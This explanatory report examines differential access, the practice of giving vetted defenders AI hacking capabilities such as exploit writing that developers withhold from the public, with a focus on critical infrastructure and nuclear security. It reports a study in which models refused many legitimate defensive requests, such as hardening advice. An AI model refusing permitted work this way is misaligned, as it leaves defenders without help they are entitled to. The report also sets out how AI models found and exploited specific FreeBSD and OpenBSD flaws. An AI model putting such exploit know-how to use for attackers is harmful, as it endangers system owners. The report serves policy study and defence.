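# Giving defenders AI capabilities withheld from the public, in nuclear security and critical-infrastructure protection

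## What it means to give an AI capability to defenders only

Differential access is the practice of shaping who can use an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Under general release, by contrast, a developer makes a model available to any customer, with the same safeguards for all. The choice matters for dual-use capabilities, which help both attackers and defenders, such as reasoning about nuclear weapons or breaking into software. The ability to break into software brought differential access into commercial practice. In April 2026, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the AI developer Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for public release and instead gave it to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair important software first.

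### One exploit, two users

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report giving Mythos Preview the source code of FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs on many servers, and asking it to find security flaws. The model worked without help after that request. It scanned hundreds of files over several hours and found a mistake that programmers had overlooked for 17 years. It then wrote a program that uses the mistake to take complete control of a server from anywhere on the internet, without a password.

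When a certain kind of message arrives, the server copies part of it into a stretch of memory with 96 bytes left, but the length check wrongly allows up to 400. An attacker can therefore write up to 304 bytes into the neighbouring memory, which holds the address of the code the machine will run next. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, usually guard against this old kind of error by adding a test value that an overflow would overwrite. Carlini and colleagues admit that, from the source code alone, they might have expected such a guard and dismissed the flaw as unusable. But it took an actual attack to reveal that the guard was missing, because FreeBSD's compiler setting adds the test value only to functions that hold arrays of characters, and the programmers had declared this stretch of memory as an array of whole numbers.

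The mistake in this story is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It is called a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know of it and so no repair exists. The program that takes over the server is an exploit, working code that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. The repair is a patch, a corrected version that the maker publishes and users must then install. A flaw with a published patch is called an N-day, and it stays open on every machine until the owner installs the patch. Attackers can also compare the old version with the new one to learn what the maker fixed.

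A proof of concept shows that somebody can reach a flaw, but it stops short of an exploit. It is often just an input that makes the program crash, and a crash is weak evidence of danger. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. The model produced a crash for 14 of them and a working exploit for 8. The six flaws that yielded only a crash may still be dangerous, since failure within a fixed budget proves little. The researchers also tested the model on 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows, 14 of which Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to attract a working attack. The model crashed the machine through 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "unlikely", so even a careful maker can misjudge a flaw before someone tries to exploit it.

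Suppose a developer refuses every request whose answer an attacker could use. The developer would then refuse to provide the FreeBSD exploit, which is reasonable, because anyone who has it can take over users' servers until they have the patch. But FreeBSD's maintainers need the same exploit, and may ask for it in exactly the same words as an attacker. Running it shows them that they should handle this bug report first, and once they have written a patch, they can run it again to check that it fails.

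Anthropic classes exploit writing with a later model, Claude Fable 5, as a high-risk activity that security professionals nevertheless perform every day. It holds that legitimate and harmful exploit writing differ in who does the work and under what authority. A filter that checks only the request cannot determine either. The company therefore blocks exploit writing in the public version until it can better limit this use to people it knows to be honest. It blocks other requests, such as those for ransomware or the sabotage of power and water systems, because it judges that attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. Vetting does not remove every restriction, since Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the scheme for approved security workers, forbids extortion and physical damage at every level. Anthropic concedes that its prohibited list still includes some techniques that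 defenders regularly use, such as evading antivirus software.

### What a developer can withhold

To withhold a capability can mean keeping back the model, its willingness to answer, or the tools and data that make its answers useful.

Withholding the model is the bluntest of these. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers decides who can use it and can cut off a customer's access. Anthropic used this control with Mythos Preview. A developer loses this control if it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters.

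A model's willingness to help depends on its safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving certain help. Many of the filters are classifiers, separate programs that label a conversation as harmful or harmless. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request that the classifiers flagged. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too.

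OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports figures that separate the effect of the outer filters from that of the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The model completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on and 2.0% with the outer filters off, which is how approved defenders get it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the same model but trained further to refuse less and to do better at some security tasks, completed 95.0%. On requests of this kind, then, the model's own refusals did nearly all the blocking, and lifting the filters for trusted users made almost no difference. OpenAI chose the requests for being advanced, so the figures are weak evidence about routine defensive work, which the outer filters also interrupt. The figures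 also don't measure the quality of the answers. On another OpenAI test, of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

The tools and data given to the model in the FreeBSD work were the source code, an isolated computer to run it on, and instructions that sent separate copies of the model to separate files. None of that is secret, and an attacker could assemble it for any open-source program. A utility's internal network diagrams, however, are secret, and a model is much less useful to either side without them.

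A developer can also give defenders a tool without giving them direct access to the model inside it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but they cannot question Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic reasons that the worst risk arises when a user can steer the model directly. That seems right, but the restriction also means that a maintainer who doubts a severity rating cannot ask Mythos 5 for the exploit that would settle the matter.

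### One model at several levels

A developer can offer one model in several versions by changing only the safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example based on a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for an exploit, the default GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a scanner for affected versions instead. Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's trusted access programme, a scheme that gives vetted users a stronger model than the public gets, or one that refuses less. For a user in the programme, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refuses to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stricter verification, prepares the live attack and breaks into a test server to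 show that it works. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

Fable 5.2 is on general release and Mythos 5.2 goes only to vetted organisations, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model. On one test of scientific research, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The public version therefore already has the restricted version's ability. Keeping that ability from attackers depends on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that the safeguards should block.

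The restricted version can also differ in ability. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers in November 2026, is a version of GPT-6 Astra specially trained for vulnerability research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI gave the model's cyber abilities the highest rating on its own risk scale.

### Who counts as a defender

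The word "defenders" covers groups with little in common. Software makers, from Microsoft to open-source volunteers, write the patches. Security firms monitor many customers' networks at once, so giving one firm access may protect organisations that never use the model. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water works, mostly depend on other people's patches. Anthropic's verification programme directs most of these operators to its lowest tier, which covers tasks like incident response and checking reported flaws. It reserves its highest tier for teams authorised to run test attacks on such critical systems.

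Defenders also differ in how much money they have. Just Security points to schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford modern defences or still use old systems that no longer get patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers subsidised access to some such defenders, including local governments, community banks and infrastructure operators.

Government cyber agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warn operators about new flaws and help them after an attack. Other parts of the same governments break into foreign systems, which complicates counting the state as a defender. Nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia in the United States) design and maintain warheads. They matter because few people elsewhere can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct and hence dangerous. Nuclear regulators license plants and set their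 security rules, and to do that well they need some idea of what an intruder with a capable model could do.

### Machines, plants and weapons knowledge

Firefox downloads its own patches in the background and needs only a restart. Operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as turbines, pumps and reactors, is much harder to patch. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance windows, software tied to one vendor, or uptime guarantees. If an office computer fails, its owner can usually restore it from a backup, but a faulty controller may leave a valve open. An exploit is therefore less useful to the defender of a power station, who is unlikely to test it on a running turbine. Anthropic classes even a security assessment of industrial control systems as high-risk, alongside exploit writing.

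"Nuclear security" has two senses that call for different rules. Specialists use it to mean protecting nuclear materials from theft and nuclear facilities from sabotage. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, argue that work on AI misuse should begin there, because the main obstacle for a terrorist group trying to build a crude nuclear device is obtaining the material, and because sabotage of a power plant could release radiation far beyond its perimeter. The experts they consulted worried mainly that a model could combine scattered public sources, such as licence applications, environmental reviews and satellite images, to identify a plant's weak points. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older systems could also sift large amounts of data. Either way, a plant's operator could use the same analysis to find and close gaps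 in its own protection, much as FreeBSD's maintainers can use the exploit.

The other sense is control over knowledge of how to build a weapon. US law treats much of this knowledge as Restricted Data, which is secret unless the government declassifies it. Defenders who learn of a gap in a plant's defences can repair it, as they can a flaw in software, but showing a weapon design to more defenders does not make the design less dangerous. Defenders in this field want the knowledge for narrower purposes, such as judging whether a model's output has revealed something that should be secret.

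### The positions and the disputes

Selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, which has made them a new centre of power in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). There are four main views on how to make that decision. Anthropic began with a small vetted group in Project Glasswing. OpenAI favours tiered access for a wide range of verified users, and rejects both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few selected organisations. Others would put government first, and US Executive Order 14409 has brought that question into federal policy. Some critics oppose reserved access altogether. The four sides disagree about whether a head start leads to repairs, what plant operators can use, what is special about nuclear knowledge, whether restricted capabilities stay restricted, and whether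 the law can define a capability threshold, the level of ability above which special rules apply.

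## The case for giving defenders more than the public gets

Most defences of reserved access rest on one argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers will obtain the capability, whether they download an open-weight model, steal a restricted one or build their own.
2. Refusing the capability to defenders does not prevent this.
3. Defenders cannot stop attacks that run at machine speed without comparable tools.
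4. Therefore, developers and governments should shape access so that it favours defenders.

Reserved access makes sense only if attackers will get the capability later than defenders can, and late enough for defenders to repair something first. If attackers already have it, a general release would equip defenders just as well, without any vetting, and would give attackers nothing new. If vetting could keep it from attackers for good, defenders would have little to prepare for. The timing also varies between attackers. A foreign intelligence agency may have its own model while a criminal gang is still waiting for one to download, so the same restriction can be useful against the gang but not against the agency.

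### Whether attackers get the capability anyway

People on both sides of the debate mostly agree that attackers will catch up, but disagree about when. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier, while *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) puts Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. David Mussington, who led infrastructure security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 2024, thinks much of that lead has already gone. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he points to AgentFlow, a research project that combined a mid-tier open-weight model with a harness, the software that directs a model through a task. It found ten zero-days in Google Chrome, all confirmed by Google.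 That is far fewer than the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, but it suggests that withholding the best model keeps less capability from attackers than it seems to. Mussington thinks a real lead remains only in attacks on industrial control systems, because general training data contain little about their protocols.

The second premise is almost trivially true of attackers who train their own model or download someone else's. It is weaker against attackers who steal access, because every vetted organisation gives them another place to steal it from. Just Security reports that at least one group gained access to Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, who favour differential access, concede that it creates a valuable target. Each new user therefore adds some protection and some risk of a leak, and the balance depends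 on who the user is.

### Whether defence needs the same tools

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). But Booz Allen Hamilton, a US federal contractor, concludes that attackers have adopted AI faster than governments and companies have adopted it for defence, according to a report described in CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up*.

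In *The Myths of Mythos*, James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, doubts that better tools are the main answer and argues that the best defence is to make attackers fear the consequences, by disrupting their networks and punishing them. That is a reason to do more than give defenders models, but it hardly shows that defenders can manage without the models, since a utility cannot punish a foreign state.

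A more serious doubt is that attackers often get in without exploiting a software flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects figures from before the current models. Attackers began with a software flaw in 20% of the breaches that Verizon counted for its 2025 report, and in 33% of Mandiant's investigations where the way in was known. Stolen passwords and deceptive emails accounted for much of the rest. A second login step helps more against a stolen password than a model that writes exploits does. If exploits become easier to produce, a larger share of attacks may start with a flaw, but attackers have no reason to give up stolen passwords and deceptive emails where those are easier still.

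The third premise is therefore true of only some defensive work. Its truth depends largely on whether "comparable tools" means equally good AI or AI that can also attack.

### Which defensive tasks need offensive ability

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability assessment, which lists weaknesses without exploiting them, from penetration testing, which usually means finding a vulnerability and breaking in through it. The distinction is also useful for other tasks.

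| Defensive task | Offensive ability needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting logs and alerts | No | The defender looks for traces of an attack and never carries one out |
| Checking configurations | No | The work consists of comparing settings with a safe standard |
| Writing patches | Little | The programmer must understand the flaw; an exploit helps to test the repair |
| Analysing malware | Some | The analyst must follow attack code but need not write any |
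| Finding flaws in code | Some | Both sides search in the same way, but the defender can stop before a break-in |
| Proving a flaw exploitable | Yes | The proof is a working attack |
| Penetration testing | Yes | The tester breaks into a system with its owner's permission |
| Emulating a state attacker | Yes, at the highest level | The tester must combine many steps and stay hidden |

Anthropic's verification programme makes nearly the same distinction. Its lowest tier covers malware analysis, while exploit development, penetration testing and attacker emulation require at least the next tier, which Anthropic calls Red Team Access.

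Exploits might look like a luxury for defenders, who want the flaw gone and have no use for the break-in. Pesoli and colleagues give an economic reason to think otherwise. They split the cost of a bug hunt into generating candidate reports, validating them, proving their impact, preparing repairs, and getting maintainers to review and ship those repairs. AI makes the candidates cheap, but someone must still check them. If there are *N* candidates, each takes *h* hours to check at an hourly wage *w*, and a share *p* turn out to be genuine, then checking costs *N* × *h* × *w* and yields *N* × *p* real flaws. The cost of checking per real flaw is

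*h* × *w* / *p*.

The number of candidates cancels out. Suppose a check takes two hours at $100 an hour and one candidate in ten is real. Each confirmed flaw then costs $2,000 in labour, however little the model's search costs. Evidence that a maintainer can run, such as an exploit, shortens the check and so lowers *h*. A model that may only report suspected flaws leaves the cost per confirmed flaw unchanged, and can increase it if more of its reports are wrong.

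Safeguards can block defenders even from tasks that need no offensive ability, for which reserved access should be unnecessary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, including 43.8% of those about hardening systems, 34.3% of those about malware and none of those about reading logs. The high rate for hardening is odd, because hardening mostly means closing off ways into a system. The paper found that refusals depended on how close a request was in meaning to other refused requests, and that offensive vocabulary raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%.

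When students said they had authorisation, the models refused 21.8% of their requests, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Perhaps the models had learned that attackers often pose as security researchers.

The models are old, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. They still help distinguish two remedies. A developer can fix refusals of hardening advice for all users by improving its safeguards, without vetting anyone. Exploit requests are harder to handle because, as in the FreeBSD case, their wording doesn't show who is asking. The developer has to find that out before the conversation begins.

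### Parity or superiority

Even where defenders need offensive ability, the premises support only parity, meaning tools as good as the attackers'. Many advocates want superiority, meaning better tools, or the same tools sooner. Mussington describes the aim of Anthropic's Project Glasswing as "defensive parity", but Ee and Kraprayoon ask how society can give defenders the widest possible lead over attackers.

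The case for giving defenders better tools than the public, rather than equal ones, depends on the claim that defenders lose when both sides have the same tools. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the usual reasons to believe this. An attacker needs one working exploit, while a defender must prevent every attack. Repairs cost more than attacks and take longer to reach users. An attacker can also rerun an unreliable model until something works, whereas a defender who installs an unreliable repair may shut down a hospital.

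The same paper then reports evidence against the inference. AI agents attacked and defended in live contests that also scored whether services stayed up. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept the service available, there was no statistically significant difference between the two sides. But a real difference may still exist, and the contest removed much of what makes real defence slow, such as waiting for a supplier's patch or the next planned shutdown.

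Defenders do have some advantages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2024) expected AI to favour them in the near term, particularly those who exploited their "home field" and moved first. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, has since predicted that offence will have the advantage in the near term, according to Axios. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the advantage differs from tool to tool and that decisions about research and deployment can shift it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the overall balance open, but it identifies a handicap for defenders that equal access would not remove. Unlike attackers, critical sectors that need reliability hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to assure their quality.

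This evidence supports giving defenders AI capabilities before the public gets them. Defenders who get a tool on the same day as attackers will usually start using it later. Early access can also have lasting benefits, since a flaw that users have patched stays closed after attackers catch up. It is harder to see why defenders would need a permanently stronger model, or how anyone would keep it from spreading.

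### The differential access framework

The idea of favouring protection over attack dates back to at least 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In 2022 Toby Shevlane described structured access, a way to do something similar with AI in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls what each user can do with it. Later, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee proposed an early warning system that would give defenders as much time as possible before news of a dangerous capability became public.

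In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, combined these strands in *Asymmetry by Design*, by Shaun Ee and co-authors. The paper was written for AI developers and introduced the term "differential access". Ee and co-authors objected that developers tend to judge a capability by its harmful uses, without asking whether important defenders could adopt it safely. They warned of an "offensive overhang", in which defenders go without a capability while adversaries build or steal something similar, leaving organisations steadily more vulnerable.

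They proposed three approaches:

- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them widely, sometimes as open weights, and encourages defenders to use them through grants, discounts or early versions.
- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk capabilities, and for some higher ones. In the sample scheme, makers of major operating systems get a model with few safeguards, smaller security firms and researchers can write proof-of-concept exploits but cannot plan a campaign against a named target, and everybody else gets the ordinary safeguards.
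- **Deny by Default** is for capabilities that could give a poorly funded hacker the powers of a state, or find and exploit flaws faster than anyone could disclose them. Only a handful of defenders get access, under constant monitoring. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments do.

Under the framework, even Deny by Default is meant to help some defenders, whereas an ordinary misuse policy lets a developer withhold a dangerous capability without helping any.

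A developer chooses among the approaches in six steps:

1. Measure the model's cyber abilities. Ee and co-authors suggest a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.
2. Set a specific goal. "Fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates for access, whereas scanning existing open-source code points to security researchers.
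3. Assess the defenders who could meet that goal, and select some.
4. Settle on one of the three approaches.
5. Plan the organisational side, such as early access, training and price.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks, filters and monitoring.

The scale in the first step is a proxy for risk, which is much harder to measure. Ee and co-authors admit that detailed threat models are still missing, and that developers can hardly justify a particular level of access without them.

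Which defenders get access depends on their maturity, meaning how well they protect themselves and how readily they can adopt AI, and their criticality, meaning how much others depend on them. "Keystone defenders", such as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business or CISA, rank high on both. Many power and water companies are critical but immature. Ee and co-authors call independent researchers and universities, which are mature but less critical, "force multipliers" because their discoveries protect many others.

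The framework gives priority to keystone defenders and to critical but immature operators. However, it recommends advanced access only for organisations that meet a baseline of security and competence, which many of those operators presumably do not. Ee and co-authors would address this mainly by giving the model to equipment makers, security firms and testing companies that already serve the energy sector. They also do not think that an exploit writer is what operators need first. Poor configuration was the main or only cause of all five attacks on infrastructure that they review. The intruders who disrupted the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 entered through a remote connection that lacked a second login step.

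Scheme A, one of four example schemes, promotes access for start-ups and established suppliers that build security products for the energy sector, and provides public test sites where they can try their products. Scheme B lets a large number of verified researchers make requests that filters block for others, such as asking for a proof of concept. The government may need to give developers legal protection under this scheme, because they could otherwise fear liability for what approved users do. Scheme C gathers a small "rapid response force" of keystone defenders who search their own products for flaws, ideally before release.

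### Testing as a service

Scheme D, "High-Capability Adversarial Testing as a Service", is for a model so capable that its owner, which could be a developer or a government, will share it with almost nobody. The owner keeps the model and uses it on the defenders' behalf, either by telling software makers about flaws the model finds or by staging an attack like one from a leading state. The defender learns where its protection failed but may learn nothing about how the model works.

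This arrangement lets defenders benefit from a realistic attack without being able to launch one, so it suits the tasks in the table that need the most offensive ability. Human teams can already do this work, but a full exercise may take weeks or months, and few people have the skill.

Some evidence suggests that AI can take over part of the work of penetration testing. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a trial that compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. One agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. However, a university network is easier to break into than a well-defended bank, and the trial did not test whether an agent could convincingly imitate a state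 intelligence service.

The harder problems with Scheme D are about trust and money. A realistic test requires the defender to open sensitive systems to the model's owner. If that owner is a government, a software company may fear that an intelligence agency will keep a flaw secret for use in its own attacks, or that a regulator will use the results against the company. A private owner would have to recover the cost of the service, perhaps by charging more than the neediest defenders can pay. An owner that wants to keep its techniques secret may release only edited lessons, which are less useful for repairs than a full account of the attack.

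### What the authors changed in 2026

Project Glasswing put something close to Scheme C into practice in April 2026. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which the 2025 report had named as possible members of such a coalition, all joined. But they think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access to a model into defensive capacity where it is needed most.

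Ee and Kraprayoon start their explanation with the "adaptation buffer", the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its general availability. Restricting a model can lengthen this period, but it also delays useful products, makes the developer's claims about the model hard for outsiders to check, and causes organisations without access to fall behind. They compare the restriction to a pandemic lockdown, which saves few lives in the long run if nobody uses the time to vaccinate.

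Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme to use that time, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines. It would give priority to energy, water, transport and communications, and to software that many sectors depend on. Engineers would turn general models into tools that a water company or a hospital can operate, and test them on digital copies of control systems before connecting them to real equipment. The programme would also send specialists to work inside organisations that cannot hire their own. As a precedent, they cite UPGRADE, a US health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on automatically finding and patching flaws for hospitals.

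They also put more weight on capabilities that favour defence, such as automated patching, tracking equipment and responding to incidents. Developers could deliberately train models for these tasks. That would ease the dilemma about access, because a model that is excellent at patching but mediocre at attacking needs fewer restrictions. It is uncertain how far developers can improve patching without also improving attacking, since both involve much of the same work to find flaws.

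Another complaint is cost. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which makes constant use too expensive for many operators. They also warn that finding flaws faster can help attackers if operators of the affected systems cannot keep up with the repairs.

The 2025 framework left most decisions to developers. A follow-up memo, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, gave the government a supporting role in evaluating models, funding research, and offering incentives and guidance. By 2026 Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt wanted the government to lead. They propose that the White House negotiate access agreements with developers on behalf of federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators, covering cheap models as well as the most powerful ones. They want agencies to search the software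 the government maintains itself for vulnerabilities, since no commercial supplier will patch it. They also want CISA and the National Security Agency to lead a pilot of autonomous penetration testing on federal networks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with CISA and industry to develop standards for automated defence.

Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, recommend a similar pilot. IAPS's *Preparing for Offensive Cyber Agents* extends the case for federally supported testing to public utilities and hospitals. These proposals resemble Scheme D. In 2025 the model's owner ran the tests because the model was too dangerous to share, but a small utility would want this arrangement because someone else supplies the expertise.

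After a penetration test, the utility still has to fix the weaknesses it found. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that trusted access, likewise, will help only if defenders can quickly prioritise weaknesses and have an effective process for repairing them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt accept that operators often cannot patch without interrupting service, and that many flaws do not justify the disruption. They therefore want national laboratories, developers and operators to build systems that recommend other protections when a patch is not feasible.

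## How Anthropic and OpenAI choose which defenders get access

For now, the developers choose the defenders themselves. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and offered more permissive versions to defenders who could prove their identity.

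Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed similarly when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tried both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, and no model before Mythos Preview had completed it. Ten runs are too few to rank the two. The companies disagreed mainly about how much they could trust safeguards and how many defenders need the strongest tools.

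### What Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's tests

In one test, Carlini and colleagues used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and came close in 29 more attempts. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, so the test measured how well the models exploit flaws, not how well they find them.

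A broader test used about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code and graded the worst crash on five levels, from an ordinary crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten fully patched targets. That is a success rate of about one in 700 entry points, but an attacker may need only one success and can repeat the search.

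Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but never checked the start. A start slightly too low does no harm, because a report of bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as a report of bytes 1 to 10. But the numbers that label the bytes eventually return to zero, and a start about two billion away from the real data makes OpenBSD's comparisons give wrong results. OpenBSD then treats the start as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashes. Anyone who can connect to the machine can cause this repeatedly.

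The search that found this flaw took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run alone cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which one it would be. A criminal gang could afford the whole search and would not need much expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

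These are the developer's own results, and outsiders could check few of them at launch. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so for some of them Carlini and colleagues published only cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that can later prove what the researchers had at the time. Security professionals hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The model also failed at times. For example, it found a memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart but could not write a working exploit for it.

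Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help, which also made it better at writing patches. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those blocks into a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-hunting tools did, but think attackers could gain more at first if developers release the models carelessly.

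### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its model through Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners besides the company itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Members could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs, and run penetration tests on their systems. In return, they agreed to share what they learned as far as they could.

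Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in usage credits. After using these, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generates. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run work on this scale.

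Axios reported that other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covers power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had not covered well. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

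Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic also chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours suppliers whose software runs in many places. A town's water company would fall far short of the standard, but might benefit if its software supplier were a member.

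Anthropic regarded the small group with access as temporary. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Glasswing. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals in security work, while a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. On 14 April OpenAI announced that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It prefers objective criteria, such as the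 "know your customer" checks used in banking, and wants to automate them over time.

In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. It had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. Such analysis helps a defender check a supplier's program for malware, but it also helps an attacker search commercial products for flaws. OpenAI therefore, like Anthropic, first gave the model only to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

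GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI intended it for work that its models still refused to do for other approved defenders, such as authorised penetration tests and red teaming (imitating a real attacker to test an organisation's defences). Even the top tier still blocked some tasks, including stealing passwords and writing malware. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models also had to use a phishing-resistant login method.

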